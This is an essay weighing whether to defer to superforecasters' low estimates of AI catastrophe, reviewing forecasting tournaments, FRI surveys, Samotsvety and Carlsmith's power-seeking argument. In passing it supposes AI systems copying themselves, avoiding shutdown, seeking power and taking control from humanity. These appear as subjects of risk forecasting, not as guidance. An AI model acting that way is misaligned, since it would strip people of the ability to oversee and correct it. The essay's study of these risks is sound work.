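# Should we defer to superforecasters on AI risk?

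## Who superforecasters are and why people defer to them

Superforecasters are people who have ranked among the most accurate in tournaments where forecasters assign probabilities to future events. In the strict sense, the word covers those who ranked near the top of the Good Judgment Project or its successors. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran that research project from 2011 to 2015. Many writers also use the word for any forecaster with a comparable record. Superforecasters mostly answer questions about politics and economics that are settled within a year.

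Superforecasters' opinions have also figured in arguments about AI since 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, ran a study called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The median superforecaster in it gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Anyone who thinks the risk is much higher or lower, such as 20% or one in a million, has to decide how much to defer to the superforecasters. Deferring means moving one's own probability towards someone else's because of who they are, beyond what their stated arguments justify.

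People in this debate often conflate how fast AI will advance, how large its effects will be, and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. A forecaster can be good at predicting one of these and poor at predicting another.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based teams compete to forecast world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Volunteers entered a probability and could change it as often as they liked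 until the question closed.

After the first year, the researchers put the 60 most accurate volunteers, roughly the top 2%, into five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Most forecasts were for one to six months ahead, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019). IARPA also picked questions on which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). A 0.38% chance of something happening by 2100 is far outside both the time range and the probability range of those questions.

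IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply, so forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. The tournament added up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. On that scale, the same forecast scores 0.02 or 1.62, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The scores below, from the second year, use this doubled scale and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

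| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, when a forecast is most useful, the superforecasters' error was over a third lower than that of the trained teams and nearly half that of untrained people working alone.

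Part of this lead was calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, for example by answering 30% to every question in a set where 30% of the events happen. The other component is resolution, the ability to tell the events that will happen from those that won't. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were better on both, with resolution accounting for a large part of the gap, though they were still slightly overconfident.

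As a group, superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, which they should have done if luck had put them at the top. Individually, Kokotajlo reports, about 70% kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters. This is strong evidence of skill, but the researchers had also given superforecasters a flattering label and put them together, so their second-year scores reflect this treatment as well as talent. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists how well they would have done without the label as an open question.

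Superforecasters also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. One participant in the online discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* attributed much of their lead to checking the news and updating. That can't fully explain their lead, which was already wide in the first week. But it is a reason for caution about questions that won't be settled for decades, where forecasters have much less relevant news to use.

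The project's combined forecasts did better still. Tetlock and colleagues put their advantage at 60% over the simple average of a control group and 40% over the other research teams. They credited roughly 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, to training, and to teams and prediction markets, and another 35% to the method of combining forecasts. The training took about 45 minutes. The combining algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result further from 50%, so that an average of 70% might become 90%. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that this helps because when many people hold different pieces of evidence and all lean the same way, their combined evidence supports a more confident forecast than their average. Superforecaster teams didn't need this adjustment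 because their members had already shared what they knew. More than half the gain from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. Much of the project's accuracy therefore came from its system for producing and combining forecasts, which a lone superforecaster doesn't have when giving an opinion about AI.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

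Superforecasters owe much of their fame to a comparison with professionals. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret material. People have since turned his report into the flat claim that "superforecasters beat the CIA by 30%".

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the consultancy Arb Research, reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that forecasters beat simple models, but they found few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and most of those were weak. The main source for the 30% figure was an unpublished paper by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and co-authors, which compared the Good Judgment Project's best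 algorithm with a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts bet on outcomes. The algorithm was 34.7% more accurate across 139 questions.

The algorithm drew on a large pool of ordinary forecasters with some superforecasters among them, so this was not a direct comparison of superforecasters with analysts. The algorithm also benefited from weighting by past accuracy, while the analysts' judgments passed through a thinly traded market. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin later estimated the advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. The plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts.

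Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, concedes most of this. Two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, write in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that no data directly compare the two groups. Their indirect evidence is that in the following year a market made up only of superforecasters performed about as well as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. This is suggestive, but it combines two comparisons from different years. The analysts also weren't a fair sample of their profession. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) points out that they had volunteered for the market, which may have attracted the better forecasters. Outsiders also don't know how often the analysts were betting on their own specialism.

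The 30% claim is therefore unproven, and a smaller advantage remains plausible. In a study of 217 questions on infectious disease, experienced forecasters beat the average expert by 3%, and people who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. In a later essay, Leech and Yagudin estimate that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probability. The Arb review gave 40% confidence that expertise could help significantly in complex fields such as machine learning.

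### The argument for deferring on AI risk

None of this evidence is about AI. The case for carrying it over runs roughly as follows.

1. Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy across many unrelated subjects, and most AI experts have no measured record at all.
2. They are well calibrated, so when they give a low probability it deserves to be taken as a low probability.
3. They start from base rates, which guards against being carried away by a vivid story.
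4. They have less personal stake in AI than people who work on it.
5. Experts have done poorly when somebody has kept score.
6. Skill at forecasting carries over, at least in part, to the question of AI catastrophe.

If all six hold, a person with no special claim to foresight should move a good way towards the superforecasters' figure.

Superforecasters' measured record is the best of these reasons, partly because it helps outsiders identify good forecasters. The best AI expert may well forecast AI risk better than any superforecaster, but an outsider can't easily identify that expert. As Leech and Yagudin observe, the practical choice may be between the best forecaster and an average expert. AI risk also depends on regulation, business, war and politics, and nobody is an expert in all of these and the technology.

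Superforecasters' calibration gives less support for deferring to them than it seems to, because the tournament tested it mainly on middling probabilities. Checking whether events they put at 0.4% happen four times in a thousand would require scoring thousands of such forecasts. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low.

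Forecasters who start from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before, are taking what psychologists call the outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the causes and details of the particular case. One tournament question asked whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate for a typical four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Almost everyone scored badly, but one surprise does not discredit the method. Kokotajlo reports that when forecasters noted which parts of their training they had used, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and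 then adjusting with the inside view.

It is hard to choose the right comparison for AI. No new technology has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low probability that AI will, but more capable species have often displaced less capable ones, which suggests a higher one. Forecasters need an inside view of what AI is to decide which comparison fits, because base rates cannot settle it. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues also warn that when rare extremes dominate a class of events, the historical record can look deceptively calm.

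Superforecasters do have less personal stake in the question than people who work on AI. People who work on AI safety mostly chose to do so because they already thought the danger was large, and employees of AI companies have a financial interest in it being small. But having less stake has also given superforecasters less reason to study the subject. Karger allows that the gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT may exist because the experts are biased or because the superforecasters don't know enough.

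Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* scored about 29,000 predictions by 284 specialists, who struggled to beat even simple statistical rules. The book doesn't show that amateurs do as well as experts, though people often cite it as proof of that. The "dilettantes" who matched the specialists were themselves experts working outside their own field, as Leech noted in a comment on the Arb review, and undergraduates did far worse than either group. The study also promised its experts anonymity and offered no contest to win, so it did not draw out their best work. Its results are a good reason to discount confident specialists, but a much weaker reason to replace them with generalists.

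The argument for deferring to superforecasters depends on their skill carrying over to new kinds of questions. Accuracy on one set of geopolitical questions predicted accuracy on others, so the skill is at least not tied to a single topic. That doesn't show that it extends to forecasts decades ahead, and superforecasters have underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

### How far to move, and by what method

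Anyone who gives the superforecasters some weight has a sound general reason to compromise with them. *Compromising improves forecasting* (Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami, 2023) reanalysed 382 of the project's questions and found that the average of a team's forecasts beat its members' individual forecasts. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because under a squared penalty the average forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual scores, though it can score worse than the best forecaster.

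Suppose someone estimates a 20% chance of extinction from AI and gives the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% equal weight. The simple average is (20 + 0.38) / 2, or about 10%. The other common method averages odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.38% is odds of about 0.0038. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.031, which converts back to a probability of about 3%. The simple average is more than three times as high, even though both methods give the two estimates equal weight. Other weights give the following results.

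| Weight on the superforecasters | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 3% |
| 75% | 5% | 1% |

Someone who gives the superforecasters a quarter of the weight and averages odds gets a lower risk estimate than someone who gives them half the weight and takes the simple average.

The simple average suits someone who thinks one of the two figures is right but cannot tell which. It hardly depends on how low the lower figure is. If the superforecasters had said 0.038%, the result would still be about 10%. Averaging odds treats each figure as a reading of the evidence and is sensitive to every tenfold difference, so the same change would lower the result from 3% to about 1%. The result therefore depends heavily on tiny probabilities of a kind that nobody has been able to check.

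The Good Judgment Project's most successful rule for combining forecasts was based on the geometric mean of odds, which counts in that method's favour. But on the project's questions, it made little difference whether forecasts were combined this way or with the arithmetic mean. For example, forecasts of 30% and 60% combine to 45% with the arithmetic mean and just over 44% with the geometric mean of odds. The two methods differ substantially when forecasts are near zero, but the tournament asked almost no questions in that range.

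## What superforecasters and other forecasters say about AI risk

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 0.38% figure comes from the XPT, which FRI ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of FRI's posts swap those two numbers, but Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with FRI, reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so there can't have been only 80. The superforecasters were superforecasters in the strict sense, and FRI recruited them with Good Judgment. FRI found the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk.

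Participants had 59 questions to forecast. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first forecast alone, then argued in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then joined mixed teams. FRI paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. It counted AI as causing extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left, and as causing a catastrophe if more than 10% of people alive died within five years. The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows.

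| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times for catastrophe.

Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but half as likely to cause a catastrophe. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

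Their teams' most common argument against extinction was that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and several doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down remote villages that posed no threat to it. This is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe. But it has little bearing on whether AI systems could take control of the world and leave most people alive, which the XPT did not ask about.

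Superforecasters also expected AI to advance slowly. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour, or would change the economy as profoundly. When FRI asked respondents to assume this had happened, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% (among the 78 who answered the survey) to 1%, while the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough because the survey did not define extinction, but someone who thinks the superforecasters misjudged the speed of AI and not its dangers should start from about 1%. The experts' figure is still six times as high, so most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do.

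### Why the two sides did not converge

After four months, neither side had changed the other's view much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody could prove them wrong for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects ordinary progress followed by a dangerous breakthrough would forecast the same way. The second is stronger evidence, because those participants were clearly wrong about what other people believed.

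Participants may also have engaged too little with each other's arguments. Some who commented on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* described slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by then. Others saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. A less worried participant complained that most of the worried camp understood machine learning only superficially. These are the memories of a few people who chose to comment, and a handful of careless answers would hardly shift a median. But the comments are a reason to doubt that participants debated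 the question thoroughly before failing to agree.

People who already feared AI were probably also overrepresented among the experts. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the world's gravest problems. According to a commenter on FRI's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the less worried experts left first, the experts' final median was too high, but nobody has shown that they did.

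The way FRI presented the questions may also have affected the forecasts. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four were 5%, near the experts' final 3%. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. An FRI employee expected a much smaller effect on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, and on experts, who mostly had settled views. That is plausible, but FRI did not run the same test on either group.

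FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between short-run accuracy in the XPT and beliefs about long-run risk, so the participants' record on questions that have since resolved also can't show whose view of long-run risk is right.

### A longer argument between 22 people

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group that discussed only AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, which consisted of eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptical about AI risk. The other eleven were concerned domain experts, whom FRI found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100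 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

FRI recruited people because they disagreed, so neither figure is an estimate of what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe. FRI wanted to find out why they disagreed, and considered four explanations.

It found moderate evidence that the two sides had engaged with and understood each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

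Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. Participants searched for "cruxes", questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. FRI calculated that the answer could be expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups, or 5%.

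Expectations about the more distant future mattered more. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the sceptics, then, gave a low figure for 2100 because they thought a disaster would take longer to arrive, though they did not think it unlikely in the long run.

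FRI's last explanation was that the two groups had different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the analogy of more capable species displacing less capable ones and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

A commenter on the report argued that this failure to persuade should count heavily against the concerned side. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, the commenter said, and this one had not moved people who had excellent forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds. But FRI had picked people who were already confident that the risk was low, and such people are harder to persuade. The objection would be powerful if FRI had picked superforecasters at random. The sceptics also failed to persuade the concerned group, which was still at 20% after 80 hours of work by the median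 sceptic.

### Samotsvety's higher estimates

Some good forecasters do not think the risk is tiny. Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that Misha Yagudin (the co-author of the Arb review), Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started as a team on a forecasting platform. It published eleven members' forecasts about AI in September 2022, while the XPT was still running. Lifland combined the forecasts by removing the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. He also gave separate results for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining Samotsvety.

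| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100* | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100* | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

*Assuming that no catastrophe prevents such AI from being built first.

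AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that transforms the economy about as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human workers would. The five forecasters were slightly more confident than the whole group that AGI would arrive by 2100, but considerably less worried about the result. Forecasters with ties to effective altruism were therefore more worried about AI, but not more confident that AGI would be built this century. With only five people, and three forecasts left after trimming, this is only weak evidence.

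Samotsvety's 25% and the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% are forecasts of different events, though people often compare them. The 25% is for a misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity, possibly without killing anyone. The 0.38% is for human extinction caused by AI. Samotsvety's members are also superforecasters mainly in the loose sense, since only a few were Good Judgment superforecasters. Most earned their places through strong records on public forecasting sites, but some joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism.

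Lifland nonetheless thought the group's forecasts deserved more weight than a superforecaster average, though he admitted he was biased. Most members had at least read a long report on the subject and discussed it over several weeks, and about five had some expertise in AI. That knowledge gave them an advantage over people who suspected that AI progress was hype. But their forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so good forecasting records and shared reading did not bring them close to agreement.

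### Two panels on one report

The report they had read, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is a better comparison. Carlsmith, a philosopher, split the risk into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the world well enough to seek power (65%).
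2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

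Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. When Samotsvety discussed the report, almost all the forecasters gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. Lifland had expected them to be very sceptical.

Good Judgment asked 21 of its superforecasters about the same report, and Carlsmith published their answers in 2023. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 was about 1%. Both panels considered the same argument and date, but only one included the sixth step, which Carlsmith thought almost certain. The gap between their estimates is therefore much smaller than the gap between 25% and 0.38%, though most of Samotsvety's members still gave a probability at least five times Good Judgment's median.

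Two people can differ modestly on each step of an argument and still reach overall estimates that are fivefold apart. For example, cutting each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by a quarter lowers their product from 5% to 0.9%. No short-run forecasting record is precise enough for us to tell whose probabilities for the steps are right.

### Forecasts in 2026

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), tracks opinion as AI changes. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* presents it as a three-year survey. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe monthly rounds of questions to 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. FRI also surveys superforecasters and the public.

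The ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risk. According to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were the most worried of the three groups on this question, so they are not complacent about AI in general. Their disagreement with concerned experts is about how likely AI is to cause disasters millions of times larger.

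FRI asked experts how likely a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity would be under different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Experts' median for AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
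| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. For someone confident that progress will be rapid, the experts' 10% is therefore a better comparison for their own estimate than the experts' 5%.

FRI's summary of the round gives no superforecaster median for catastrophe, so it does not show whether superforecasters have moved from the 2.13% they gave in 2022. The experts' 5% is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT, even though AI had advanced a great deal in between. The most likely reason is that FRI recruited a broader group of experts this time. If so, much of the gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT came from which experts took part.

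In September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which asks four leading AI models for probabilities and reports the median. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results: a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Four of FRI's panels have now estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100.

| Panel | Year | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
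|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | 5% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | 12% |
| AI models | 2026 | 12.3% |

The models' estimate is a problem for anyone who defers to superforecasters purely because of their record. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting on questions that are settled fairly soon. If short-run accuracy were enough reason to trust a forecast about 2100, we should trust such models about as much as superforecasters, yet the models' estimate is nearly six times as high.

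Part of that difference may come from the four years between the two forecasts, since the models had data on AI progress that the superforecasters lacked. The models also learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about AI risk by people who worry about it, so their figure may partly repeat the experts' views. The models' estimates for 2050 varied, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

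## Whether forecasts decades ahead can be trusted

Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were about events one to six months away, so its results can't show whether anyone can forecast the year 2100. The little evidence on longer forecasts comes from elsewhere.

### The record of old forecasts

In 2019 Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, because his employer, Open Philanthropy, relied on such forecasts when making grants. He looked for studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts, and found a few with serious flaws. He thought about checking some collections himself, but decided the results wouldn't be worth the effort. Finally, he commissioned a new study from researchers who had already done a relatively transparent one, and set them a target of at least 400 forecasts.

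That study was also hard to learn from. The researchers treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, even when it wasn't one. In 1975, for example, someone forecast which antennas the deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. The researchers marked this wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. In its notes on the study, Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

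Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why past long-range forecasts teach so little.

1. Many were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but not how accurate they had to be.
2. Some were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million people in 2000, but the sources that the researchers found had no figures for exactly that year.
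3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration.
4. Checkers usually had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending a trend, so they couldn't tell how difficult the forecasts had been.
5. Forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever went back to check.
6. Very few studies could show why some forecasts were more accurate than others.
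7. The forecasts may have had little in common with the ones Open Philanthropy needed.

He concluded that "it is difficult to learn much of value from those exercises". He had no good evidence that long-range forecasting works or that it fails, and he planned to keep making such forecasts so that Open Philanthropy could eventually learn from its own.

Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems. Tetlock has said that experts' accuracy in his 2005 study declined towards chance five years out, and people sometimes use this to dismiss longer forecasts. Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed. The typical gap between experts' probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years and about 16 for forecasts of mostly three to five. The experts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes over the shorter period and about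 13% over the longer one. But their accuracy couldn't decline much, because they predicted so little of the variation even over a year or two.

Unpublished Good Judgment data are more encouraging about superforecasters. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance in telling which events would happen, while superforecasters were well above chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, though one year is a short base for extrapolating to the end of the century.

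### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked a few dozen specialists and well-educated generalists for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, the last of which ended in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored two sets of these forecasts. One set was about whether countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Brazil would openly become nuclear powers, and the other was about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

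The researchers compared the forecasts with two simple rules. One always predicted no change, and the other always used the rate at which such changes turned out to happen as its probability. The second rule had an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known those rates in advance. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 1, while IARPA's ran from 0 to 2.

| Question and time ahead | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
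|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, neither group beat the simple rules at five years, when almost nothing had changed. At 25 years, the experts' error was half the base-rate rule's. They had given an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from non-experts. On borders, both groups beat the simple rules, but at 25 years their error was only about an eighth lower than the base-rate rule's, and expertise made no difference.

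Some forecasts decades ahead therefore contain real information, but this study was small. It had 47 forecasters, 15 of them nuclear experts, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, which they acknowledge favoured the forecasters.

Political scientists who commented on the study tried to explain why expertise had helped with forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Paul Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), suggests that proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss key points. In their reply, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock and his co-authors endorse a similar idea from Daniel Treisman, that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that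 everyone sees them. Building a bomb takes well-understood steps, while borders move for many local reasons.

What AI systems will be able to do is partly a technical question, and this study gives some support for trusting specialists over generalists on such questions. Whether companies and governments will keep those systems under control is more like the question of borders, where specialists had no advantage. But the generalists in the study weren't superforecasters, who might have done better.

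The study also shows the danger of judging forecasts of catastrophe by their record. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73. Until a rare disaster happens, the forecaster who gives it the lower probability scores better, so decades of good scores can't show that this forecaster was right about the risk.

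People also tend to underestimate how risk builds up over time. A constant 1% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). When forecasters in Tetlock's study gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years, most raised that figure too little for the longer periods. Superforecasters who made the same mistake about AI would give too low a figure for 2100. This is only a possibility, because the calculation assumes the same risk every year, which few people expect of AI.

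### Events without precedent

Tetlock's forecasters could count past cases of nuclear proliferation and border changes, since both had happened before 1988. AI has never caused anything like human extinction, and the base rate for such an event depends on whether we compare AI with past technologies or with the arrival of more capable species. We could also compare warnings about AI with earlier predictions of the end of the world. Those all failed, which suggests that the warnings are probably wrong too, but this evidence is limited because nobody would be alive to count a prediction that had come true.

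Even people who agree to compare AI with past technologies can get very different figures, depending on how many technologies they count as comparable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, estimates the chance of something that has happened *s* times in *n* cases as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). If 20 past technologies were comparable to AI and none caused extinction, the formula gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. If 1,000 were comparable, it gives about 0.1%. The XPT medians for superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) fall between these figures.

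Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity, thinks such comparisons are mostly worthless. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, told the economist Robin Hanson that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. He wrote that people who offer analogies tend to choose them after deciding what the answer ought to be.

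He developed the objection in a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepts that the outside view works for everyday tasks. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. The outside view works in such cases because the next essay is no more different from the earlier ones than they are from each other.

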